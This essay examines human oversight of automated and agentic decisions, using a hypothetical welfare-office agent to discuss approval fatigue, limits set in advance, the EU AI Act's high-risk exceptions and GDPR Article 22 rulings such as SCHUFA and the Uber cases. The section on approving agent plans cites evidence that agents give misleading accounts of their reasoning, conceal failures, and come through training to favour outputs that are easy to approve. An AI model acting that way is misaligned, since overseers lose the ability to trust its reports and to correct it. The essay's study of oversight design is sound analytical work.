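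On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If the text covers only weapons that select and engage targets, as the US directive's definition does, software like Maven will fall outside it as well.

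### Approving one step of an agent's plan

AI agents blur the line in a different way. An agent pursues a goal through many steps, such as searching records, editing files and writing to people, and it chooses most of those steps itself. It usually asks a person to approve some of them. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, observes that a user who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue that goal.

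Suppose the welfare office buys an agent to prepare its decisions. The agent processes the claim of the woman who lost her warehouse job and finds the April income in her tax record. It submits one step to an officer for approval, a letter requesting proof within seven days that she didn't work in April. The letter is polite and the request is lawful, so the officer approves it. The next step in the agent's plan is to close the claim if no proof arrives. The woman is staying with her sister that week and doesn't see the letter.

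The officer approved the letter, but nobody asked the officer whether the April income needed explaining. The payslip in the file already explained it. The officer may not have known that a missed deadline would end the claim. As with the office that automates its grants, the officer's role depends on which decision is being considered. The letter could not go out without the officer's approval, which puts that decision at level 5 of the scale. If the agent closes the claim by itself and then notifies the officer, the claim as a whole is at level 7.

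To decide on the plan, the officer would have to know what the agent had already done, which options it had dropped, and what it would do once approved. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), an approver has to assess each decision point as an expert in the task, anticipate unintended outcomes, and keep track of the plan, the agent's current state and its earlier actions. Much of that information is long and technical, and the agent produces it faster than anyone can read it. After enough prompts, people develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

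Showing the officer a plan would help, but only if the agent sticks to it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. They also cite evidence that agents can give misleading accounts of their own reasoning and conceal failures. Passi argues in *Agentic AI has a Human Oversight Problem* that effective human oversight of agents is currently infeasible, partly because of gaps between the goal, the plan and its execution.

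Mitchell and colleagues still think that better design can do a lot. One of their proposals is action gating, in which the agent must get explicit verification before it starts a consequential course of action, and may have to offer alternatives instead of a single step to accept or reject. An officer who saw "write to the applicant" next to "check the payslips first" would have had a real choice. Another proposal is batch review, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and presents it all at once. The officer would then see the letter together with the rule for closing the claim. But the batch must not take effect until the officer has reviewed it, because otherwise the review can only improve the handling of later claims.

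Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a plan that is already running. That distinction is fair, but their claim that using agents wears down the abilities needed to supervise them is less certain, since it rests partly on self-reports and on research about older kinds of automation. The problem in the welfare office doesn't depend on fatigue, however, because a well-rested officer would also have found nothing wrong with the letter itself and approved it.

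### Limits set in advance

If approving single steps gives a person so little control, it may be better to decide beforehand what an agent is allowed to do. The office could let its agent read tax records and draft letters, but block it from contacting employers, closing claims or reducing payments. Baum and Laux argue that this anticipatory oversight still works when an agent acts too fast, too opaquely and on too large a scale for people to react. The person in charge then judges whether the range of permitted decisions is narrow enough, rather than whether each decision was acceptable.

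The main argument for such limits is that the alternatives often come too late. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks might not work on agents, and that some of their actions are irreversible. For example, stopping an agent doesn't recall an email it has already sent. The paper also points out that close oversight is expensive and can defeat the purpose of an agent, which is to work on its own.

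Limits also save the officer's attention. Suppose an agent asks for 40 approvals in a day, one of them for a harmful step, and the officer has the energy to think properly about ten. If those ten are random, the harmful step has a one in four chance of being among them. If the office lets the agent take 35 routine steps without asking, the officer can think about all five that remain. This works only if the harmful step is among the five, so whoever writes the limits has to recognise in advance which kinds of step are dangerous.

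Singapore's government takes a similar approach in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The voluntary framework advises organisations to restrict an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data from the outset, and to define significant checkpoints that require human approval. A separate document from researchers, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), assumes that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends placing human decisions at defined points according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Under that approach, an agent could look up a tax record without approval but would need approval to close a claim.

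The *Consensus* also proposes relaxing the approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. That seems sensible, but it matters where the evidence of reliability comes from. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which tired people approve outputs quickly, the developer counts the approvals as successes, and training then favours outputs that are easy to approve. An agent could similarly gain more freedom because officers approved its work without reading it. The office would do better to judge the agent on a random sample of cases that someone has checked from scratch.

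Limits set in advance govern types of action, but many errors occur within a permitted type. An agent that mistakes March wages for April earnings can still follow every rule about which records to read and which letters to send. The limits also do nothing for an applicant who wants a human to consider her case, unless one of them requires an officer to open the file before the claim closes.

It also matters whether anyone revisits the limits. Baum and Laux count limits as human involvement only if somebody can watch how the agent behaves and revise them. They treat a limit that nobody can revisit as ordinary design. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) would classify measures that act before or during operation as control, which it distinguishes from oversight. This difference in terms could cause problems if a law requires "oversight" and an office responds with a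 list of blocked actions that it never reviews.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is still working out how existing law applies to agents. It opened a call for evidence on 8 October 2026, according to Rijo's (2026) *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. The 37-page document covers six themes, including accountability and automated decision-making, and sets out what the ICO expects and where it wants evidence on each. It creates no binding rules. JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* reports that the ICO had already taken the position that organisations remain responsible for how they process personal data, even when an agent acts autonomously. The welfare office therefore could not blame the agent for closing the claim. The ICO will draw on the evidence for a statutory code of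 practice on AI and automated decision-making, which it will take into account when it enforces the law.

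## How the EU AI Act classifies systems that only advise

The EU AI Act classifies a system mainly by the use its provider intends for it. The system's level of automation has little effect on its category. A tool that advises an officer on unemployment benefit can therefore be subject to the same requirements as one that refuses claims by itself.

An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 of the Act in two ways. The first is if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess the product. The second is if its use is listed in Annex III, and the welfare office's tools fall into this group. Their provider has to determine whether the tool is an AI system, whether its intended purpose matches a listed use, whether it profiles people, and whether one of the four exceptions in Article 6(3) applies.

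The most detailed guide to these steps is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission wrote them partly for the market surveillance authorities that will enforce the Act. Several of the worked examples are about benefits offices.

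### AI systems and their intended purpose

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate its outputs. The Commission notes that some software, including some automated decision-making systems, doesn't meet this definition. A program that compares an applicant's wages with a fixed limit probably infers nothing in this sense. An office could therefore use a simple formula to refuse claims automatically without being covered by the Act, even though the Act covers a tool that only summarises files. The rest of this section assumes that all five designs are AI systems.

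Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. The list is exhaustive, but the Commission can amend it. Point 5(a) covers systems meant for public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services, such as unemployment benefit, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A system that only evaluates eligibility matches this description even if it never issues a decision. Eligibility includes how much a person should receive.

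Point 5(a) does not cover some software in a welfare office. The Commission's examples are a system that only suggests which official should handle an application, and one that assesses claims from companies rather than people. Software that identifies people who need preventive care is also not covered, as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them. Point 5(a) does cover this software if it also evaluates who is eligible for a screening.

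The provider describes the system's intended purpose, but the Commission tries to prevent providers from using careful wording to avoid high-risk classification. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or sales material promote them. For example, a tool labelled "for background information only" would get little protection from that phrase if the brochure showed an officer using it to clear a backlog of claims. Similarly, if a provider presents a general-purpose tool as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the tool's intended purpose.

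The Act defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose, so an authority has the difficult task of judging whether the provider invited a use or merely could have predicted it.

An office can also take on a provider's duties by accident. If it buys an ordinary chatbot and changes the chatbot's intended purpose to assessing benefit claims, it can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25.

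### Why a reviewer does not change the category

In paragraph 70 of the draft, the Commission states that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of an Annex III system, because it cannot change the system's purpose or area of use. The FRA interviewee wondered whether "one just presses the button". On the Commission's reading, the system would have the same intended purpose whether the official studied each case or just pressed the button.

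It also means that designs D and E belong to the same category. The difference between a gate and a switch matters a great deal to an applicant when the officer is absent, but it doesn't affect this step. It matters more under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because Article 22 applies to decisions based solely on automated processing.

Under paragraph 71, the type and degree of human involvement may help show that a system falls within an exception because its task is narrow and procedural, preparatory, or limited to improving work a person has finished. But a provider can't exempt a system simply by requiring a human to take part.

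The two paragraphs are consistent if one treats the person's role as evidence of what the software does. For example, if officers always work from the complete file and use a tool only to find page numbers, that helps to show that the tool is an index. A tool that recommends refusal is not an index, however carefully the officers work.

### Profiling removes the exceptions

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it would otherwise qualify for an exception. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. AI processing is always automated, so the provider has to check whether the system uses personal data and whether its objective is to evaluate personal aspects of someone.

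The Commission says that sorting people by age, sex or height isn't necessarily profiling, because profiling requires some prediction, assessment or judgement about them. It also gives the example of a customs system that uses container numbers, routes and payment methods to estimate whether goods break import rules. The system evaluates the goods, although it uses information about the businesses involved.

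Another example is a tool that looks for departures from a company's past hiring patterns. Such a tool could normally qualify for an exception, but this one also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. That counts as profiling, so the tool loses the exception even though the people it profiles aren't the job applicants.

The provider of Design C clearly cannot claim an exception, because a fraud-risk score predicts an applicant's behaviour from her personal data.

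Profiling makes a system high-risk only if the system's intended use is listed in Annex III. For example, the Commission doesn't count software that classifies bank customers for personalised marketing under the credit-scoring use, provided the classification isn't used to assess their creditworthiness.

### The four exceptions

A system that falls under Annex III and doesn't profile anyone can avoid high-risk classification by meeting one of four conditions. The Commission wants providers to interpret all four narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

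The exception for narrow procedural tasks covers software that changes the format or arrangement of information without evaluating it. A system may sort school applications by the grade the child is applying for. In a visa office, it may scan documents, convert them to text, file them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. It may also flag incomplete forms so that the office can return them. The exception does not apply if the software labels documents "useful" or "less useful", scores or ranks them, or hides some of them from the official, because these evaluations can affect the assessment.

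A system may also improve the result of a completed human activity. In one of the Commission's examples, managers at a consultancy write promotion reports and assign the ratings. An AI writing assistant then tidies the language and flags wording that may be biased, but doesn't change any score or outcome. The Commission notes that the legislature deliberately chose the word "improve" instead of "review", and that an improvement should not alter anyone's rights or economic position.

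This is hard to apply because the Commission also accepts software that flags errors or contradictions in finished work. Suppose such a tool flags that a payslip contradicts the completed refusal of the woman who lost her warehouse job. If the officer then reverses the refusal, her economic position changes a lot. Presumably the tool keeps its exception because it only points to the contradiction and leaves the new decision to the officer. It would lose the exception if it proposed a substantially different decision, but flagging a contradiction that undermines the refusal can come close to proposing one.

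The third exception covers software that compares completed decisions with earlier ones, for example to find inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. The Commission describes a quality assurance system that analyses public officials' past eligibility checks. In the welfare office, such a system might reveal that one officer refuses late-wage cases that everybody else grants.

Software under this exception can affect the outcome more than software under the others, because its findings may lead a person to replace the original assessment. The Commission therefore requires that the person complete the assessment first and that the software only compare it with past decisions. The software may not derive criteria from those decisions and propose a new result. A person must then properly review any discrepancy using both the original evidence and the software's output, so the software has to explain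 the discrepancy, not just flag it. This requirement for human review fits awkwardly with paragraph 71, where the Commission mentions only the other three exceptions as cases where human involvement can count.

Finally, a system may perform a preparatory task, such as indexing, searching or linking files. This comes before the assessment, while a narrow procedural task can also take place during it. One example is a tool that gives officials references to the relevant legal provisions, information on jurisdiction and internal guidelines. Another compiles employees' attendance records into monthly reports without scoring or flagging anyone.

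Paragraph 108 contains the most important limit on this exception. If a system's output informs a person's assessment, the task counts as preparatory only if the output is a general input, such as supplementary information. The Commission considers a system's role decisive if it produces "a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case".

"Decisive" is too strong for some of these systems, because an officer who would have found the payslip and granted the benefit makes the final decision, whatever the system recommended. But the rule is easier to apply than the counterfactual test, because an authority can see from a system's design whether it makes recommendations, and can't see at that stage how future officers will respond to them.

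### What counts as material influence

The four exceptions all exist because the systems they cover typically don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Commission reports that, under the Act's recital 53, this means the systems have no impact on the substance of decision-making, and thereby on its outcome, whether a human or a machine decides.

A system must meet one of the four conditions to be exempt, so a provider can't rely on low influence alone, for example by arguing that officers usually ignore the system's recommendations. A provider who meets a condition doesn't have to prove separately that the risk is low. But the concept of material influence guides how to read each condition, and the Commission's examples suggest that fairly little influence counts as material.

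In one example, software flags benefit applications for possible fraud, and a human case handler then investigates. The system is still high-risk, because a flag can lead to extra scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. Software that assesses claims for unemployment support and ranks them by priority is also high-risk, because the order affects when people receive their money. A third system assesses whether an outside body should examine a healthcare application in depth. The Commission treats it as high-risk even if a case handler decides whether to forward the application.

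These examples extend influence to the route an application takes, even if the applicant gets her money in the end.

The Commission gives two examples of chatbots that inform a case handler, who makes the final decision. A chatbot that answers factual questions, such as how old the applicant is, qualifies for an exception from high-risk classification. A chatbot that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility, with answers tailored to her case, is high-risk because it does part of the legal assessment.

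Whether a system is high-risk can also depend on who is assessing the applicant. Point 5(b) of Annex III covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, but not systems used to detect financial fraud. The Commission applies this exception even when the fraud system's output later feeds into the credit assessment, as long as fraud detection is its main purpose. Point 5(a), which covers public benefits, has no such exception. Software that checks income statements for forgery could therefore be high-risk at a welfare office but not at a bank. One possible justification is that someone turned away by one bank can try another, while usually only one office pays unemployment benefit.

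### Systems built from several parts

A provider might try to avoid the high-risk category by dividing a system into modules that each do something minor. Under paragraph 75 of the draft, the Commission would treat several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. A component that forms part of such a system loses its exception under paragraph 90. Both paragraphs also apply to AI agents that work through linked actions.

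The agent found the woman's April income, drafted a letter asking for proof and would have closed her claim when no reply came. It is high-risk as a whole because the steps together end her claim, even though searching the tax record looks preparatory and sending a standard letter looks procedural.

The Commission still allows exceptions for procedural and preparatory functions that are genuinely separable from the high-risk system, provided they do not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. Read literally, this condition is demanding. The office might use one program to turn paper forms into text and another to recommend decisions from that text. The first program would seem to lose its exception because it feeds the second, even though this kind of conversion is a standard example of a procedural task.

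It is also unclear who should classify a system that the office assembles from two suppliers' products. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how Article 25 divides responsibility along the supply chain.

### The five designs

Applying these steps to the welfare office gives the following results.

| Design | Matches point 5(a)? | Profiles people? | Exception available? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
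| A: retrieves legal provisions | Yes | No | Preparatory task | Exempt, if it gives only general references |
| B: summarises the file | Yes | Not if it only condenses | Procedural or preparatory task, on conditions | Uncertain |
| C: gives a fraud-risk score | Yes | Yes | None | High-risk |
| D: recommends grant or refusal | Yes | Probably | None | High-risk |
| E: refuses after 24 hours | Yes | Probably | None | High-risk |

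The classification of designs D and E doesn't depend on whether they involve profiling, because a specific recommendation or a decision about a case rules out the exceptions anyway. The Commission lists close equivalents of designs C, D and E as high-risk.

Design A stays exempt only while it deals with the law in general terms. If the officer types "wages paid after the job ended" and the tool returns the relevant sections of the statute, it closely resembles the Commission's example of a preparatory system. If the tool reads the woman's file by itself and picks the provisions that apply to her, it has started to analyse the case and is more like the legal chatbot, which is high-risk.

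Design B is difficult to classify. The Commission gives two examples that favour an exemption. In the first, software summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits. It is exempt because it only summarises and the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. In the second, software transcribes and summarises a conversation between a case handler and an applicant. It is also exempt, in so far as the case handler was present and can check the summary.

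On this basis, design B would be exempt if the provider limited it to condensing the file and required the officer to check the original. But the Commission also says that software performs more than a procedural task when it sorts information into "useful" and "less useful". A summary does this with every sentence it keeps or leaves out. An officer who reads only the summary that leaves out the woman's payslip will probably refuse her, even though the summary doesn't recommend refusal. Such an omission affects the substance of the decision, and the exceptions are meant to exclude systems that do this.

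The required check doesn't fully solve the problem. An official who has to review the "relevant information" in a report needs to know which information is relevant, and the summary is the most convenient guide. If the official reads the full report instead, the summary has little benefit. The conversation example is stronger, because the case handler heard what the applicant said and may notice if the summary leaves something out.

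A reasonable reading is that design B is exempt when it helps an officer navigate a file they will read anyway, and high-risk when the provider sells it as a replacement for reading. The wording of a summary can also matter. "Received wages on 10 April" reports a fact, while "income inconsistent with the claim" evaluates the case. A language model could write either sentence, depending on the prompt and perhaps varying from one run to the next, so the provider would have to test the tool's output before relying on the exception.

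### Self-assessment by the provider

The provider decides whether an exception applies and, according to the Commission, must document its assessment before putting the system on the market or into service. It should describe the system's intended purpose and Annex III use, identify the exception, and explain why it applies and why the system doesn't profile people. The provider also has to register the system in an EU database, and the Commission encourages buyers to check the entry.

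The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept this registration but reduced the information providers must enter. Providers must still show the full assessment to a national authority on request.

If the provider of design B classifies it as exempt, neither the provider nor the welfare office that uses it has to meet the high-risk duties, although other laws still apply. An authority can later examine the classification and require the provider to bring the system into compliance and take corrective action. If the authority finds that the provider misclassified the system to get around the rules, it can also penalize the provider.

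### The case for leaving the reviewer out

The main argument for paragraph 70 is that a system's purpose determines what is at stake. An applicant who loses her unemployment benefit is in the same position whether a machine refused her or an officer followed the machine's advice. Classification also has to happen before the system is in use, when nobody knows how closely officers will read their files.

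The provider can also promise a human reviewer at little cost to itself by adding one sentence to the instructions that requires an officer to read every file. If this takes ten minutes per file, an office with 50,000 applications a year needs about 8,300 hours of reading, or roughly five full-time officers. The provider doesn't pay for these officers, and the office may decide that it can't afford them.

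Another reason is that Article 14 requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. If a provider could leave that category by promising oversight, it would also escape the duty to make the oversight work.

This approach includes some tools that do little harm. An experienced officer may use a legal chatbot only to check rules they already know, yet the chatbot is in the same category as software that refuses people automatically. The provider's classification of a recommendation tool is also the same whether an office spends an hour or a minute on each file. Even a system that only grants benefits is high-risk. The Commission defends this on the grounds that the authority may later reclaim money granted by mistake, which is a fair concern when people have already spent it.

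Classifying a tool as high-risk doesn't ban it, and the resulting duties can be justified for a system that affects thousands of claims. They are harder to justify for a small provider whose legal search tool would be high-risk only because its answers are slightly too specific. Such a provider may remove useful features to stay exempt.

Some providers may instead reword a system's advice without reducing its influence. A tool could replace a recommendation to refuse with "April income exceeds the limit" under the heading "Points to consider", giving the officer much the same advice. This should still count as an evaluation of the case, but an authority would have to examine the outputs to discover this, and a provider that has classified its own system as exempt has no reason to draw attention to them.

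The more serious objection is that the exceptions again rely on a promised reviewer. The summariser of medical reports is exempt partly because an official must check the reports. Once it is exempt, the Act's oversight duties no longer apply, so they do not require the office to give the official enough time to check. The Commission's argument against trusting a promised reviewer applies to design B as much as to design D. It would be more consistent to exempt a summariser only if it would be safe without that check, or to require evidence that the check takes place.

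The argument for ignoring the reviewer when classifying design D seems strong. In offices where officers are busy, a recommendation can settle most cases, and those offices are where oversight duties are most useful.

### When the rules apply

The Act's rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards for complying with the rules were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems.

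The amendments did not change the four exceptions. The new paragraphs in Article 6 narrow what counts as a safety component and which outside product assessments matter for high-risk classification (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

If a provider puts an Annex III system on the market or into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules generally apply only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A welfare office that starts using design D in November 2027 and does not significantly change it could therefore use it for about two years and eight months before the high-risk duties apply. At 50,000 applications a year, the office would make about 133,000 decisions in that time.

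Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a template for fundamental rights impact assessments. From 2 December 2027, certain deployers of Annex III systems will have to complete an assessment before they start using a system.

The European Commission doesn't seem to have adopted the final classification guidelines yet. Its website still presents the May text as a draft. The Commission had planned to consult the AI Board, which advises on how the Act is applied, before adopting a final version. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) doesn't list the guidelines among the topics of the 18 November meeting, and Uuk's newsletter of 24 November doesn't report their adoption. Paragraphs 70, 71 and 108 could therefore still change, as could the examples of summarisers on which the classification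 of design B depends.

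## When a human signature does not stop a decision being automated

Involving a human reviewer can exempt a decision from the GDPR's strictest rules, though it doesn't change a system's category under the AI Act. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It applies if the welfare office's software refuses a claim without any officer taking part, but may not apply if an officer was involved.

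### What Article 22 restricts

The rule applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing (which includes profiling), and it affects the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting without human intervention. Refusing someone unemployment benefit is at least as serious.

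Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the Court of Justice of the EU treats it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation may still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A welfare office would normally need a law that authorises it, because it has no contract with its applicants and somebody without an income can hardly refuse consent.

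Safeguards apply even when an automated decision is permitted. The organisation has to tell people that it decides automatically and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. People must also be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. These rights would let the woman who lost her warehouse job learn that the system had counted her April income and ask an officer to look at the payslip.

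European regulators reject a literal reading of "solely", which would let an organisation avoid these rules by having someone click a button. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on Dutch case law, their guidelines require meaningful human involvement, which means that the intervention must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

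### A credit score as a decision

A German lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

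The data protection commissioner of Hesse rejected her complaint. She then went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice (CJEU) whether producing the score was already a decision under Article 22.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that producing a credit score automatically is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated scores automatically. The score's effect was significant because the German court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The score therefore played "a determining role".

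This reasoning makes the signature at the bank much less important, because the Court looked at the earlier step, in which software computed the score without human involvement. A bank employee may well have signed OQ's refusal, but nothing the employee did later could make the scoring less automated.

The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring, because it hadn't made the decision. The bank generally couldn't explain it either, because it didn't know how the scoring worked. An applicant could ask both and still not find out why her score was low. Workday makes a similar argument to SCHUFA's in the California hiring case, saying that employers make the decisions.

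This kind of scoring is now prohibited unless one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant statute regulated how companies use scores but not how agencies produce them.

*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that regulators and courts have since applied Article 22 to other automated credit checks. Austria's data protection authority ruled certain credit scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025, and in November a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it calculates individual scores. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

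### When a lender draws strongly on a score

As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores. Following the scores in "almost all cases" is therefore enough, but the CJEU didn't give a percentage, so it is unclear how much less would be.

How often a lender departs from applicants' scores overall is a poor guide to how it treats people with low scores. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications, 200 of them with scores below its threshold, and departs from the score in 5% of all cases. If it uses those 50 departures to lend to people with low scores, it refuses 150 of the 200, or 75%, which is hard to call "almost all". It would refuse all 200 if it instead used the departures to turn down people with good scores. Even a lender that departs from the score in 40% of all cases could refuse everyone with a low score, if its 400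 departures were all refusals of people with good scores.

A better measure is how many low scorers the lender refuses. If it departs from the score for only 5% of the 200, it refuses 190, and the facts closely resemble those in SCHUFA. If it departs from the score for 40%, it refuses 120, and a court would probably struggle to call the score decisive for the whole group, at least if the lender's staff consider each application.

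But the lender could depart from the score in 40% of low-score cases and still decide some of them automatically. It might automatically refuse the 100 people with the lowest scores, then consider the other 100 individually and accept 80 of them. For the bottom 100, the score plays a determining role even under a strict reading of the judgment.

A high refusal rate doesn't prove that a lender relies on the score, either. An employee who studies every application may turn down 95% of the low scorers because they can't afford the loan. Under the counterfactual test, this employee makes the final decision if they would have granted the loan when the file showed the score was wrong. A court could reasonably conclude that such a lender doesn't draw strongly on the score. However, the employee would be no more able than OQ's bank to explain how the score was calculated, so the gap that worried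 the CJEU would remain to the extent that the score influenced the decision.

The test also makes an agency's legal duties depend on how its customers use its scores. The same SCHUFA score may be a decision if the bank receiving it always follows it, but only information if the bank is more careful. SCHUFA may not know which banks always follow its scores.

### Uber's two reviewers

The Uber cases in Amsterdam were about how much a person has to do before a decision no longer counts as automated. Four drivers challenged Uber's decision to close their accounts permanently for alleged fraud. Uber said its software only flagged possible fraud, which a specialised team then investigated. Two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021, the district court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention" and dismissed the claim, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District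 Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the ruling, reports that Uber hadn't explained how its employees influenced the decisions. The court also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court reasoned that Uber hadn't shown that the work of its risk team in Kraków was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

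The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. Nobody disputed that the interview took place, and the court thought it made real human intervention sufficiently plausible.

Both courts heard much the same account of Uber's procedure. The district court accepted it, while the appeal court looked for evidence that employees had made a difference in these drivers' cases. The appeal court found that Uber had failed to show what the employees did, not that they had done nothing. It seems fair to put the burden of proof on Uber, since a driver can't know what happened in an office in Kraków.

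The interview is weaker evidence than it looks, because an employee can conduct one after making up their mind. The fourth driver's answers may have had no chance of saving his account. Figures on how often Uber reinstated drivers after an interview would have been more informative. According to WageIndicator, the court had no figures or examples of cases in which the risk team contacted a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, then based its decision on that conversation.

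### The €825 million fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 for decisions in which it found no human involvement. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, says that Uber automatically deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. Drivers suspected of fraud lost access temporarily. Those with low customer ratings lost it temporarily or, if their ratings stayed low, permanently. The AP also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about these decisions.

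The case began when a human rights organisation took complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator, the CNIL. The AP led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The effect was significant because drivers couldn't earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked. In an AP statement quoted by PPC Land, deputy chair Monique Verdier said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

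Uber rejects part of this account. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations, Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber also says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. It considers the fine disproportionate. The AP says Uber has stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

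The number of drivers affects the size of the fine, but not whether the decisions were automated. The brevity of the suspensions doesn't help Uber much on that point either. If software blocks a driver on Monday and an employee restores the account on Thursday, the driver has already lost three days' income on the software's decision alone.

The AP has also been working on the harder cases, where a person does take part in the decision. PPC Land reports that the AP's draft guidance of March 2025 would require human assessors to have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm, and to use that authority when warranted.

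### The UK's definition

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Article 22C requires safeguards, including the chance to contest a decision and get a human to intervene, and Article 22D lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful involvement in particular cases. These articles replaced the old Article 22 on 5 February 2026, under changes made by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

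The UK version is more permissive than the EU's. It generally allows significant automated decisions if the organisation provides the safeguards. Under these articles, a British welfare office could use design E for ordinary unemployment claims but would have to meet stricter conditions for a disability benefit that depends on medical records.

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance on automated decision-making from the UK regulator, the ICO, gives five criteria for meaningful human involvement. The person should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should also be trained well enough to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should consider the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

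The ICO wants organisations to apply these criteria to every decision about a person and to keep a record of what the human did. It rejects ad hoc spot checks. If a manager checks 50 of 1,000 automatic refusals, no human has been involved in the other 950.

A human must also be involved before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while someone can still change it. Building the system doesn't count, because its designers never see the individual case. Baum and Laux's anticipatory role is excluded for the same reason. Typing in the applicant's data doesn't count either if the system then decides by itself.

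The ICO seems generous in accepting one of its examples as meaningful involvement. An employer's clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. If the clock was wrong, a manager who looked only at its data would find nothing to contradict the flag. The criterion about relevant factors would be more useful if it clearly required the manager to look beyond the system's own record, for example by asking the employee.

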